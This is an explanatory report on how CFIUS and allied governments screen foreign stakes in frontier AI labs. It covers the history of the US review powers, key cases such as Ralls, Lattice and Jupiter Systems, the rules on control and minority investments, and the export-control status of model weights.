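# CFIUS and allied review of foreign investment in AI companies

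## Why governments review foreign stakes in AI companies

In foreign investment screening, a government examines deals in which a foreign investor buys all or part of a domestic company. Officials assess whether a deal endangers national security, and they can clear it, attach conditions or try to stop it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews these deals. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, but only the president can prohibit a deal. Presidents have done so 11 times, mostly in the past decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Britain and other allies have their own screening laws.

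These laws are now relevant to the frontier labs, the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) have all taken foreign investment, some of it from funds that Persian Gulf governments own or back.

### What a stake carries

An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company. Its holder has a claim on profits, through dividends or a higher sale price for the stake. Most shares also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect the board of directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve large decisions. Big investors in private companies often negotiate additional rights. They may get a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer who attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. A contract can also give them information rights, meaning regular access to accounts and sometimes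 to technical plans, or consent rights, meaning that the company needs their agreement before taking certain steps, such as selling itself.

A company can split these rights among different people. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is an unusually thorough example. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Class A, which is sold to the public, has one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but almost no voting rights, and its holders are mainly Anthropic's business partners. Class T belongs to a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and it elects the majority of the board. A single Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. Employees get Class E, which lets them vote on only a few questions. An investor who bought every Class A share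 would still lose a general vote to the founders and would have no say over most of the board seats.

The price of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the power it carries. A partner with $10 billion of Class N stock has almost no vote, while a much smaller investor with a board observer seat at another company hears about its plans as they develop. Under US law, the test is power. Under *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an investor can have control through a "dominant minority" of the votes as well as through a majority, whether or not the investor ever uses it. Since 2018, US law has also covered some stakes that fall short of control.

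The identity of the investor matters as much as the rights that come with the stake. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and several of the largest grew out of oil revenue. Its managers may want a good return, as private investors do, and much of the time they probably behave the same way. But they answer to a government that also has a foreign policy, an intelligence service and an army, and that can replace them if it wants something besides profit. A sovereign fund can also often hold an investment for longer than a private fund, because it has no outside clients who might withdraw their money.

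A full CFIUS review lasts up to 45 days, according to the committee's annual report for 2025. A deal that involves foreign government control then goes to an investigation of up to 45 more days, unless officials have already determined that it will not harm national security. The same report lists investors who call for particular attention: those under a foreign government's control, those who buy repeatedly into one sector, and those with significant ties to third parties who might harm the United States. Because third-party ties count, officials can examine a friendly fund's business partners as well as the fund itself.

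### The need for outside capital

Frontier labs accept such investors because their bills far exceed their income. They need specialized chips and data centers to train and run large models, and they commit to much of this capacity years in advance. Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments when it launched its share sale, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). It was still making a loss in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. This ratio somewhat overstates the burden because revenue had grown 47 percent in a single quarter, but no company could cover such a gap from its own sales.

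Few investors can supply the sums that the largest AI companies raise. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that three companies committed $110 billion of it, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Much of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Nearly a quarter of the round came from SoftBank, a foreign company, though one based in Japan, an allied country. Sovereign wealth funds are among the few other investors large enough to matter. MGX, an AI investment fund backed by the Abu Dhabi government, was one of five investors that led a further portion of about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

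The stock market has since become an alternative. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and a private share sale alongside it brought the total to $107.3 billion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). A listing spreads ownership across many buyers, who get votes and published accounts but no private information about the company. It may make a lab less dependent on a few rich funds. But the total is less than an eighth of Anthropic's computing commitments, and part of it was owed to existing shareholders who were selling their shares.

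### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US officials divide the risk in a deal into three parts, defined on CFIUS's website. The threat is the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security. The vulnerability is whatever about the American business leaves national security open to harm. The consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability. CFIUS needs credible evidence of the risk before it blocks a deal's progress or imposes conditions. It must also find that other laws, apart from the president's emergency economic powers, do not give the government adequate authority to address the risk. For instance, if export controls already keep a technology in the country, CFIUS may have no grounds to act on that technology.

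A serious risk requires a threat, a vulnerability and consequences for national security. A hostile government that buys a bakery chain may intend harm, but it gains little to exploit. A stake in a missile maker exposes a grave vulnerability, but officials may see no threat if the buyer is a pension fund from a close ally. The outcome of a review of an AI lab can therefore depend on who the investor is and whether the deal includes a board seat or only shares.

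On July 29, 2026, the Treasury published a table of the risks that CFIUS finds most often. *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the table's eight categories as critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. The table, which CFIUS presents as illustrative only, has no entry for AI, but several of its categories fit a frontier lab closely.

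Technology transfer is the most obvious concern. A lab's central asset is its model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's permission and train away its safeguards. In the CFIUS terms used in the table, the vulnerability is that the business develops sensitive technology or know-how, including technology with military uses, and the consequence is its transfer to a hostile party. The danger comes from what may accompany the shares, such as technical briefings, visits by the investor's engineers, or a joint data center abroad where the model runs, because shares alone do not give anyone the weights. Know-how is even harder to protect, because a director who has heard how a lab trains its models cannot return the information.

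A foreign investor might also gain access to user data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and jobs, and companies upload internal documents. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to find people to blackmail or recruit. The obvious remedy is to deny the investor access to the data, which is easier to check than whether a director has passed on an idea.

Government contracts involve two more of the categories, product integrity and supply assurance. If a military agency relies on a model, an investor with enough influence over the lab might degrade the product or withhold it, though a shareholder with 2 percent and no special rights could not. CFIUS is concerned about businesses that supply the government and about sensitive fields with few alternative suppliers, and frontier AI fits both descriptions. The concern about supply extends beyond government customers,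 because a lab decides who may use its best model, in which countries and on what terms. A shareholder with consent rights over those decisions could favor its own side.

Foreign states can also gain access to a lab without investing in it, by hacking its computers or recruiting an employee. A review of a share purchase addresses these risks only to the extent that the new investor would increase them.

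### Screening attaches to a transaction

CFIUS has authority over deals rather than companies in general. It says its review considers only a transaction's effects on national security and the risks that arise from it. If a lab guards its model weights badly but all its investors are American, CFIUS can do nothing about it. Once a foreign investor seeks a stake that the law covers, the poor security counts as a vulnerability in the risk test, and CFIUS can ask the lab to fix it as a condition of approval.

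CFIUS has legal authority to review four kinds of deal, which the regulations, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, call "covered transactions": deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, certain minority investments in sensitive businesses, later changes in an investor's rights that could produce either result, and arrangements meant to evade the law. In one official example, a foreign company buys 10 percent of a sensitive US business and gets no special access or rights. The business later enlarges its board and lets the investor appoint a director. That new right is a covered transaction, even though the investor has bought no more shares. In an example of evasion, a foreigner secretly gives an American the money to buy the shares.

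Investment review lets a government set conditions on how a company runs itself, but only when a covered investor buys in or acquires new rights. This power therefore depends on how the company chooses to raise money, not on how dangerous its products are. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a lab with the world's most capable model if all its owners are American, but it can review a less capable lab that gives one foreign fund a board seat. Other laws, including export controls, apply to a lab regardless of who owns it.

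Most filings are voluntary, but a deal that the parties never filed stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once CFIUS clears a deal, a "safe harbor" protects it from a second review unless, for example, the parties misstated something important or broke their conditions. The government therefore has the most bargaining power just before it clears a deal, since afterwards it is largely limited to the terms it obtained. Outsiders seldom see those terms because the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the parties tell it, and even the fact that they filed.

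### Two governments, two questions

A foreign stake in an AI lab may benefit the investor's government and the lab's home government in different ways. By reviewing the stake, the home government can gain a say in how the company is run without owning any of it. The conditions that CFIUS attached to deals in 2025 included government-approved security officers, independent audits, limits on where a company could keep its data, and promises to keep supplying federal agencies. Many such terms bind the American company as well as the foreign investor. However, CFIUS adopted measures or conditions for only 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12 percent.

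An investor's government may gain only a financial return from the stake. It may also gain voting power, information about where the technology is heading, or the goodwill of executives who will need another $10 billion next year. Reviewers would find it hard to write a condition against that goodwill because it doesn't depend on any shareholder right.

Either gain can occur without the other. A review might leave a Gulf fund with only its claim on profits while giving the US government a monitor inside the lab. Or a stake might be too passive for CFIUS to review, so the US government gains nothing from it, but the fund's owners still have a friendly relationship with the company's management.

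### The main laws

- **1975:** President Gerald Ford sets up CFIUS by executive order. At this stage, as the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS Handbook* (2024) explains, the committee can monitor foreign investments but has no explicit power to block them.
- **1988:** Congress passes the Exon-Florio amendment, which allows the president to suspend or prohibit a foreign purchase on national security grounds.
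- **2007:** The Foreign Investment and National Security Act gives CFIUS itself a basis in statute.
- **2018:** The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extends review to some minority stakes and some purchases of land.
- **2021:** The UK Parliament passes the National Security and Investment Act, which takes effect in January 2022.
- **2023:** President Joe Biden orders the Treasury to restrict certain American investments in Chinese companies that work on sensitive technologies, including AI.
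- **2025:** Congress puts limits on such outbound investment into statute.

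## 1975 to 2017: how the US president gained the power to block foreign purchases

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, leaving the governments of exporting countries with more income than they could spend at home. Members of Congress feared that these governments would buy up American companies, and some proposed strict limits. President Ford created CFIUS by executive order on May 7, 1975, partly to head off such limits. The committee could only monitor and advise, and it met just ten times between 1975 and 1980.

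### A veto for the president

In 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu proposed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chipmaker. The secretaries of defense and commerce objected, fearing that the American military would come to depend on Japan for essential chips. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger, so the objection was more to Japan's growing strength in chips than to foreign ownership.

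President Ronald Reagan had no convenient way to stop the sale. He could have declared a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, but that would have meant treating a company from an allied country as an extraordinary threat. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 because of political pressure, though no legal order required it to.

The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 let the president block mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business, without declaring an emergency. The president could stop a pending deal or order the buyer to sell a company it already owned. Reagan soon delegated the reviews to CFIUS, but the decision to prohibit a deal stayed with the president. The amendment became Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and is still the basis of CFIUS's work.

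George H. W. Bush was the first president to use this power. In February 1990 he ordered CATIC, a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts that CATIC had bought a few months earlier. No president issued another such order for 22 years. The threat of one still influenced buyers during that time, because those who expect to be blocked usually prefer to withdraw quietly.

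### State-owned buyers and the Dubai ports

In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a defense electronics company majority-owned by the French state, tried to buy the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt American conglomerate. It dropped the bid after the Pentagon objected. That year Congress passed the Byrd amendment, which required CFIUS to conduct a full investigation if a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase could affect national security. Before the amendment, CFIUS had decided for itself which deals to investigate fully after the first 30-day review.

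Treasury officials and many members of Congress disagreed about the second condition. The officials thought it allowed them to skip the investigation if the first review had settled every concern, while the members believed they had made the investigation compulsory.

This disagreement became public in 2006. Dubai Ports World, a port operator owned by Dubai's government, was buying the British company P&O, which ran terminals in several American ports, including Baltimore, Miami and New Orleans. CFIUS obtained written security promises from the company and cleared the purchase in January after a 30-day review. When the news reached Congress in February, members of both parties were furious that a state-owned Arab company could take over port terminals without a full investigation, less than five years after the September 11 attacks.

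President George W. Bush defended the Dubai Ports World deal and threatened to veto any bill against it, but the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block it. The company backed down and later sold the American terminals to an arm of the insurer AIG. CFIUS's approval had protected it from a presidential order, but not from Congress. The affair is an awkward precedent for Gulf investment in the frontier labs, because the OpenAI investor MGX is backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which, like Dubai, is part of the United Arab Emirates.

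Congress responded with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007. The act established CFIUS in statute, so a president could no longer abolish it by order, and made senior officials personally responsible for its decisions. It required an investigation when a foreign government would gain control or when the deal involved critical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids, unless senior officials at the Treasury and the agency leading the case determined that the deal would not harm national security. The act also required an intelligence assessment of each deal and regular reports to Congress, and it wrote into law CFIUS's practice of negotiating security conditions with the parties.

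### A review under the current rules

CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists nine regular members: the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for farm-related deals. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Labor take part without a vote, and five more White House offices observe.

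The Treasury generally wants to keep the country attractive to investors, while the Defense Department worries about its suppliers. In 2025 the Treasury set up a technical office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help with reviews. A case about model weights would need their expertise.

When a foreign fund agrees to buy a large stake in an American AI company, the parties can start with a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or reply that it cannot reach a decision based on the form. In that last case, the parties may file a notice or risk closing without clearance.

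The parties can also skip the declaration and file a notice. The 45-day review begins when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete, and the parties may first spend weeks discussing a draft with CFIUS. The intelligence agencies assess the investor, and the member agencies send the parties questions with short deadlines. If the parties answer late, CFIUS can reject the notice and they have to start again.

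If concerns remain at the end of the review, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS may then clear the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. A case that goes through every stage takes up to 105 days from the acceptance of the notice, or 120 with the extension. Parties who run out of time during negotiations often withdraw and refile, which starts a new review.

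CFIUS cleared 67 percent of the deals it handled in 2025 within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the first 45 days of a notice, not counting days when the government had no funding. Those funding lapses paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total that year, longer than a complete review should take.

The government must keep a filing and its contents confidential, but the companies can announce a filing themselves. Congress can get information under restrictions, and some may become public in court. The president must publicly announce his decision in any case that reaches him. Such cases are rare, and the public usually learns nothing official about deals that CFIUS clears or persuades the parties to abandon.

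Parties have a reason to go through this procedure because a cleared deal gets safe harbor, which protects it from a second review. A deal also gets safe harbor if the president announces that he will not act. The protection does not lapse merely because the technology turns out to be more dangerous than expected. This limitation matters for AI investments because a company may develop a far more capable model a year after CFIUS has cleared its investor.

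### The president's findings and the limits of judicial review

The president must make two findings before prohibiting a deal, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) against the Chinese company Suirui. He must find credible evidence that leads him to believe the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security." He must also judge that other laws are not enough to deal with the danger. CFIUS must make the same judgment about other laws before it acts.

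The word "might" means the president does not have to find that the investor has done anything wrong or plans to. The law lists factors he may consider, including the capacity of domestic industry to meet defense needs and the effect on critical technologies, but he decides how much weight to give each. Under the law, his findings and decision "shall not be subject to judicial review."

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* tested how far this ban reaches. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the Sany group, a Chinese manufacturer of heavy machinery and wind turbines. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies with the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls notified CFIUS only after the purchase closed, and CFIUS ordered it to stop construction. In September 2012 President Barack Obama ordered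 Ralls to sell the projects and remove its equipment from the sites, although nobody had shown the company the evidence against it.

Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled in its favor. The judges held that the ban on judicial review protected the president's decision but did not stop courts from reviewing whether the government had followed a fair procedure. Ralls had acquired property rights under Oregon law when the purchase closed, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process. The government therefore had to tell Ralls what action it was considering, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided. The court rejected the argument that Ralls had given up these rights by buying first and notifying CFIUS later.

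The judgment entitled Ralls to a fairer hearing but did not restore its wind farms. It did not allow courts to decide whether the danger was real or require the government to disclose classified evidence. A president can hear an investor's reply, reject it and issue the same order again. The court also relied on Ralls already owning the property, so an investor whose deal has not closed may have a weaker claim. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

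According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), CFIUS now sends the parties "due process letters" that explain its concerns and, as far as possible, the unclassified information behind them.

### Aixtron and Lattice

Chips helped bring about the 1988 law, but no president prohibited a deal over chip technology until December 2016. That month Obama stopped a Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German company. Aixtron made machines that deposit the thin crystal layers used in some advanced chips and in LEDs. The Treasury said the risk came from the military uses of Aixtron's technical knowledge and experience, to which its American business had contributed.

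Obama's order applied only to the American business, but the whole takeover, worth about €670 million, collapsed within days. Germany had approved the purchase in September and withdrawn its approval in October, so the American order was not the only obstacle. The case still illustrates the reach of US review, because a foreign company with a valuable American subsidiary may need US consent to a sale abroad.

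In September 2017 President Donald Trump blocked the $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that makes chips customers can program for different tasks after manufacture. The buyer, Canyon Bridge, was a private equity firm with money from the Chinese state. The companies had filed with CFIUS three times, hoping to agree on conditions. The White House gave four reasons for the order: the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the importance to the US government of a secure chip supply, and the government's use of Lattice products.

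These two orders brought the total since 1988 to four. They concerned know-how and supply chains in a largely commercial industry, and the same concerns now apply to AI companies. Both buyers wanted full ownership. If a Chinese fund had instead bought a small stake in Lattice and sent an observer to its board meetings, CFIUS probably could not have reviewed the deal, because the law still covered only deals that could give a foreign buyer control. Congress closed much of that gap in 2018.

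### Jupiter Systems and the first suit to enforce an order

For decades nobody knew what would happen if a buyer disobeyed a presidential order. The case that answered this began in February 2020, when Suirui, a Beijing company that makes videoconferencing software, bought Jupiter Systems of California for $7.5 million. Jupiter makes processors that combine many video feeds on a wall of screens, and its customers included every branch of the US military, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). The companies did not tell CFIUS about the deal. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that Suirui thought the deal was too small to be worth the cost of filing.

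CFIUS found out four years later and contacted Jupiter in March 2024. It obtained a notice in October, and by December it had concluded that Suirui's ownership could expose government data or allow someone to disable critical systems. One concern was that 8.9 percent of Suirui belonged to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) adds that a listed Chinese military company had the right to appoint a Suirui director. CFIUS had examined the buyer's own shareholders, and it could do the same with a fund that invests in an AI lab.

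Suirui and Jupiter rejected the security conditions that CFIUS offered. CFIUS then rejected their notice because they had answered its questions late, and they refused to file another. In April 2025, CFIUS opened a review without them. On July 8, Trump prohibited the purchase, more than five years after it had closed, and gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. The order also immediately restricted access to Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems and American facilities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

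By then it was hard to know what information had already left the company. Jupiter's former chief executive told The Wire China that he had refused to share the software code and customer data that Suirui's founder wanted. A former head of sales who is loyal to him says Suirui gained access to the whole system after he left. Jupiter's director of operations told the court that Suirui had never sought its technical data. A forced sale cannot resolve this question or remove any knowledge the former owner has gained. An order against an investor in an AI lab would have the same weakness if it came as late.

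Suirui did not sell, even after the government extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026. Six days after the final deadline, the Department of Justice filed what it called the first suit of its kind. The department asked the court to compel the sale and to put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court, while the case continued.

Suirui said it was willing to sell but also needed the Chinese government's approval. Its founder told US officials that he reported each meeting with them to the Chinese authorities. Jupiter's director of operations testified that NanoLumens, an American company, had proposed to pay up to $10.5 million, and that Suirui had refused because it did not expect Beijing to allow a sale to an American buyer. NanoLumens described the talks as only exploratory. Even so, an investor's government can obstruct a sale that the US government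 has ordered, at least while the investor fears its own government more than an American court.

On May 26, 2026, Judge Amir Ali granted the receivership. Both sides accepted that he could not review the president's findings. The government also argued that the companies could not raise due process claims in his court, since the law sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Ali disagreed, but he found that CFIUS's letters had probably given the companies the fair hearing that *Ralls* requires. He examined the question of urgent harm himself rather than treat the government's word as sufficient proof, and concluded that Suirui's control was a danger even without evidence of misconduct, because of what it made possible.

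The ruling was preliminary, and Suirui still owned the business but no longer controlled it. The companies appealed, and on June 3 Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. As of early July, according to Freshfields, the D.C. Circuit was considering whether Ali had been right to appoint the receiver, while his court still had to decide whether to compel the sale.

Jupiter may not survive long enough for the answer to matter. The Air Force suspended purchases after Trump's order, although another part of the Defense Department later resumed buying. In June the receiver warned that the company would run out of cash by mid-July. The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026) reported that by August 9 Jupiter was close to bankruptcy and Suirui was still fighting the orders. Suirui had made the only offer of rescue money.

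## 2018 to 2020: how US review was extended to minority stakes

Until 2018, CFIUS had no authority to review minority stakes that gave the investor no control. According to the website PolicyRisk, concern about Chinese investment in American technology companies led to that year's reform.

Officials also had trouble finding the deals they could already review. In 2015 the Chinese conglomerate Fosun bought Wright USA, an insurer whose customers included CIA and FBI officials. The purchase gave Fosun access to the names, job titles and personal details of tens of thousands of intelligence officials, some of them undercover, according to *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), a comment to the Treasury from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Nobody had notified CFIUS of the deal, and it looked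 into the purchase only after it closed. Canyon Bridge, which tried to buy Lattice, was registered in Delaware and had an office in Silicon Valley. It first planned to present itself as American and skip the review, but Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to file.

Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. The act gave CFIUS authority over some minority stakes and let it require filings for the first time. An early draft would also have covered joint ventures that send American technology abroad. After companies objected, Congress left those ventures to export controls, which it rewrote in the Export Control Reform Act, part of the same bill. CFIUS relies on export control lists to decide which technologies are sensitive.

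The detailed tests are in the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which took effect on February 13, 2020, as part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Control

The old test of control still applies to every American business, sensitive or not. An investor has control if it can decide important matters for the company. These matters are listed in the eCFR and include selling the main assets, closing a research facility, approving the budget, ending significant contracts, and hiring or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology. They also include setting the company's policy on secret technical information, so an investor who could dictate how a lab guards its model weights would probably control the lab in the legal sense.

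In the official examples, control depends little on the size of an investor's stake. A foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes has control if it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and so does an investor with 9 percent that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. These include a veto over the sale of the whole company and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. An investor with 20 percent that has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive does not have control either.

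CFIUS has applied the test more strictly than these examples suggest. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls* reports that the committee has long treated control as closer to "substantial influence," and has found it where the investor took a single board seat and a stake of as little as 15 percent, two percentage points more than in the example where the investor has no control.

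CFIUS can also count several investors' stakes together. Five foreign investors who own half of a company between them control it if they have an arrangement to act together, such as voting as a block, but not otherwise. Officials also consider whether the same foreign government is behind several shareholders, so two funds from one Gulf state could not rely on keeping each stake small to avoid a finding of control.

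### Covered investments

The 2018 act added the covered investment, a minority stake that CFIUS can review although it gives no control. The company must be a TID US business (the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data), and the investor must gain at least one of three rights, which FindLaw and Cleary Gottlieb set out:

- access to important technical information that the company has not published
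- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement in substantive decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive data, other than by voting shares

A minority stake does not have to reach a minimum size to be covered. One official example treats a 4 percent stake with an observer seat as a covered investment. Under the Treasury's rules, a right to be consulted can count as involvement in a company's decisions even if the investor never uses it. Ordinary financial reports do not count as technical information, so access to them alone does not bring a stake under review.

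Three kinds of business qualify as TID US businesses. The first produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops critical technologies. The second owns or services certain critical infrastructure, such as undersea cables and parts of the power grid. The third holds sensitive personal data on US citizens.

### Passive stakes, funds and convertible notes

A foreign investor may buy up to 10 percent of the votes in a US business without making a covered control transaction, but only if the investment is solely passive. The investor must have no intention of exercising control and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. The exception does not apply to an investor who takes any of the three rights in a TID US business.

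Many foreigners invest through private funds instead. In a typical fund, a general partner chooses and manages the investments, and limited partners supply most of the money. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory board without making a covered investment. The general partner must manage the fund alone and must not be a "foreign person" as the rules define it. The limited partner must not have a say over the fund's investments, be able to remove the general partner on its own, have access to the technical secrets of a company the fund invests in, or hold any other right that makes a stake a covered investment.

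Suppose a fund buys 10 percent of a sensitive company and takes a board seat, and one of the fund's foreign limited partners also receives the company's technical information. In a similar official example, the limited partner has to file but the fund does not. According to a post on the legal blog network LexBlog, CFIUS has also confirmed that it can require the names of all of a fund's limited partners, even if the fund has promised them confidentiality.

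Start-ups often raise money with convertible notes, loans that turn into shares on a future event such as the next funding round. The Treasury's rules call these contingent equity interests. To decide whether to count the future shares when the investor buys the note, CFIUS considers how soon the note will convert, whether the investor can trigger the conversion, and whether the resulting number of shares and rights can be determined yet. If CFIUS leaves the future shares out, it can still act on any rights the note gives immediately, such as a board observer seat.

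An investor might buy a passive stake first and take the observer seat only after filing with CFIUS. According to LexBlog, this is risky because, under CFIUS guidance on staged deals, the parties may have to file before the passive purchase.

### Excepted foreign states

CFIUS does not review non-controlling stakes held by certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, known as excepted investors, as covered investments, and the main filing requirements do not apply to them. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, the exemption was temporary at first for the United Kingdom and New Zealand, while the US government assessed their screening systems. An investor must also meet tests of where it is based, who sits on its board and who owns it, so a Chinese-owned company in London would not qualify. CFIUS can still review any purchase that gives an excepted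 investor control.

Japan, France and the Gulf states are not on the list of excepted foreign states. SoftBank therefore faces the same jurisdictional tests as an Abu Dhabi fund when it buys a minority stake in an American AI lab, although officials would probably judge the threat from each investor differently.

### When filing is compulsory

Most filings are still voluntary. A filing is mandatory only if CFIUS has authority to review the deal and the deal meets either of two tests, one based on export licenses and the other on government ownership.

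**The export license test.** The parties must file if the company develops a critical technology and would need US government permission to export it to the investor. Steptoe's *Proposed CFIUS Rule Would Change and Clarify CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements* explains that under a trial program that began in 2018, the duty depended instead on the industry in which the company used its technology. The Treasury switched to the export license test in 2020. A LexBlog post predicted that the change would mean fewer mandatory filings by investors from allied countries and relatively more by those from China.

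The eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires the company to determine whether it would need an export license for the investor's own country and for the country of anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the votes in the investor. The company must usually ignore exceptions that would let it export without a license, but some count, including one for many encryption products. It uses the technology lists in force when the parties signed a binding agreement, or at an earlier date if one of several other steps came first. A technology that Commerce adds to the lists between signing and closing does not create a duty to file, although CFIUS may be able to review the deal.

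The parties must also file with CFIUS when a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in that investor. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, the investor must acquire at least 25 percent of the votes in the US business, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. Officials add together the stakes of a country's national and regional governments, such as those of the United Arab Emirates' federal government and Abu Dhabi.

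Indirect holdings also count. In the official example, a government owns 75 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of company A, which is buying 30 percent of a sensitive American business. Because B is A's majority owner, the rules treat it as owning all of A, so the government's interest in A is 75 percent. If B owned only 49 percent of A and was not its parent, officials would multiply the two holdings (0.75 × 0.49) to get 36.75 percent. The parties would not have to file under this test because that is below 49 percent.

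If a general partner runs the investor, however, only the government's share of the general partner counts. A Gulf state could supply 90 percent of a fund's money as a limited partner without having a substantial interest in the fund, as long as the state owned less than 49 percent of the general partner. A state that owns the general partner has a substantial interest even if outsiders supplied nearly all the money. The rule is based on the power to direct the fund, which makes sense for a passive limited partner. But it leaves out the informal influence of a government that supplies most of a manager's capital and may be asked for more.

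CFIUS can waive the government ownership test for an investor that has cooperated with the committee before and can show that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. Compulsory filings are due at least 30 days before closing, as either a declaration or a full notice. Of the 140 declarations that CFIUS assessed in 2025, the parties identified 51 as compulsory.

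### Whether a frontier lab is a TID US business

The eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes weapons, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens in its definition. It also covers emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, and items on the department's export control list that are controlled for certain reasons, such as regional stability. The definition has no separate entry for AI, so model weights are a critical technology only if Commerce controls them in one of these ways.

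In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of advanced AI models. The entry applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Companies needed a license to export these weights to any country unless an exception applied. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* listed this as a regional stability control, which matches the wording of CFIUS's definition of critical technologies. On paper, any lab with such a model therefore became a TID US business.

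The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to repeal it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. CFIUS's test for whether parties must file is whether an export license "would be required," and Commerce had promised only not to enforce its rule. On a literal reading, a lab and a Gulf fund therefore had to file if the lab offered the fund an observer seat during this period.

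The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, removed entry 4E091 on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal. Since then, model weights have had no entry of their own on the control list, and they do not count as a critical technology merely because the model is powerful.

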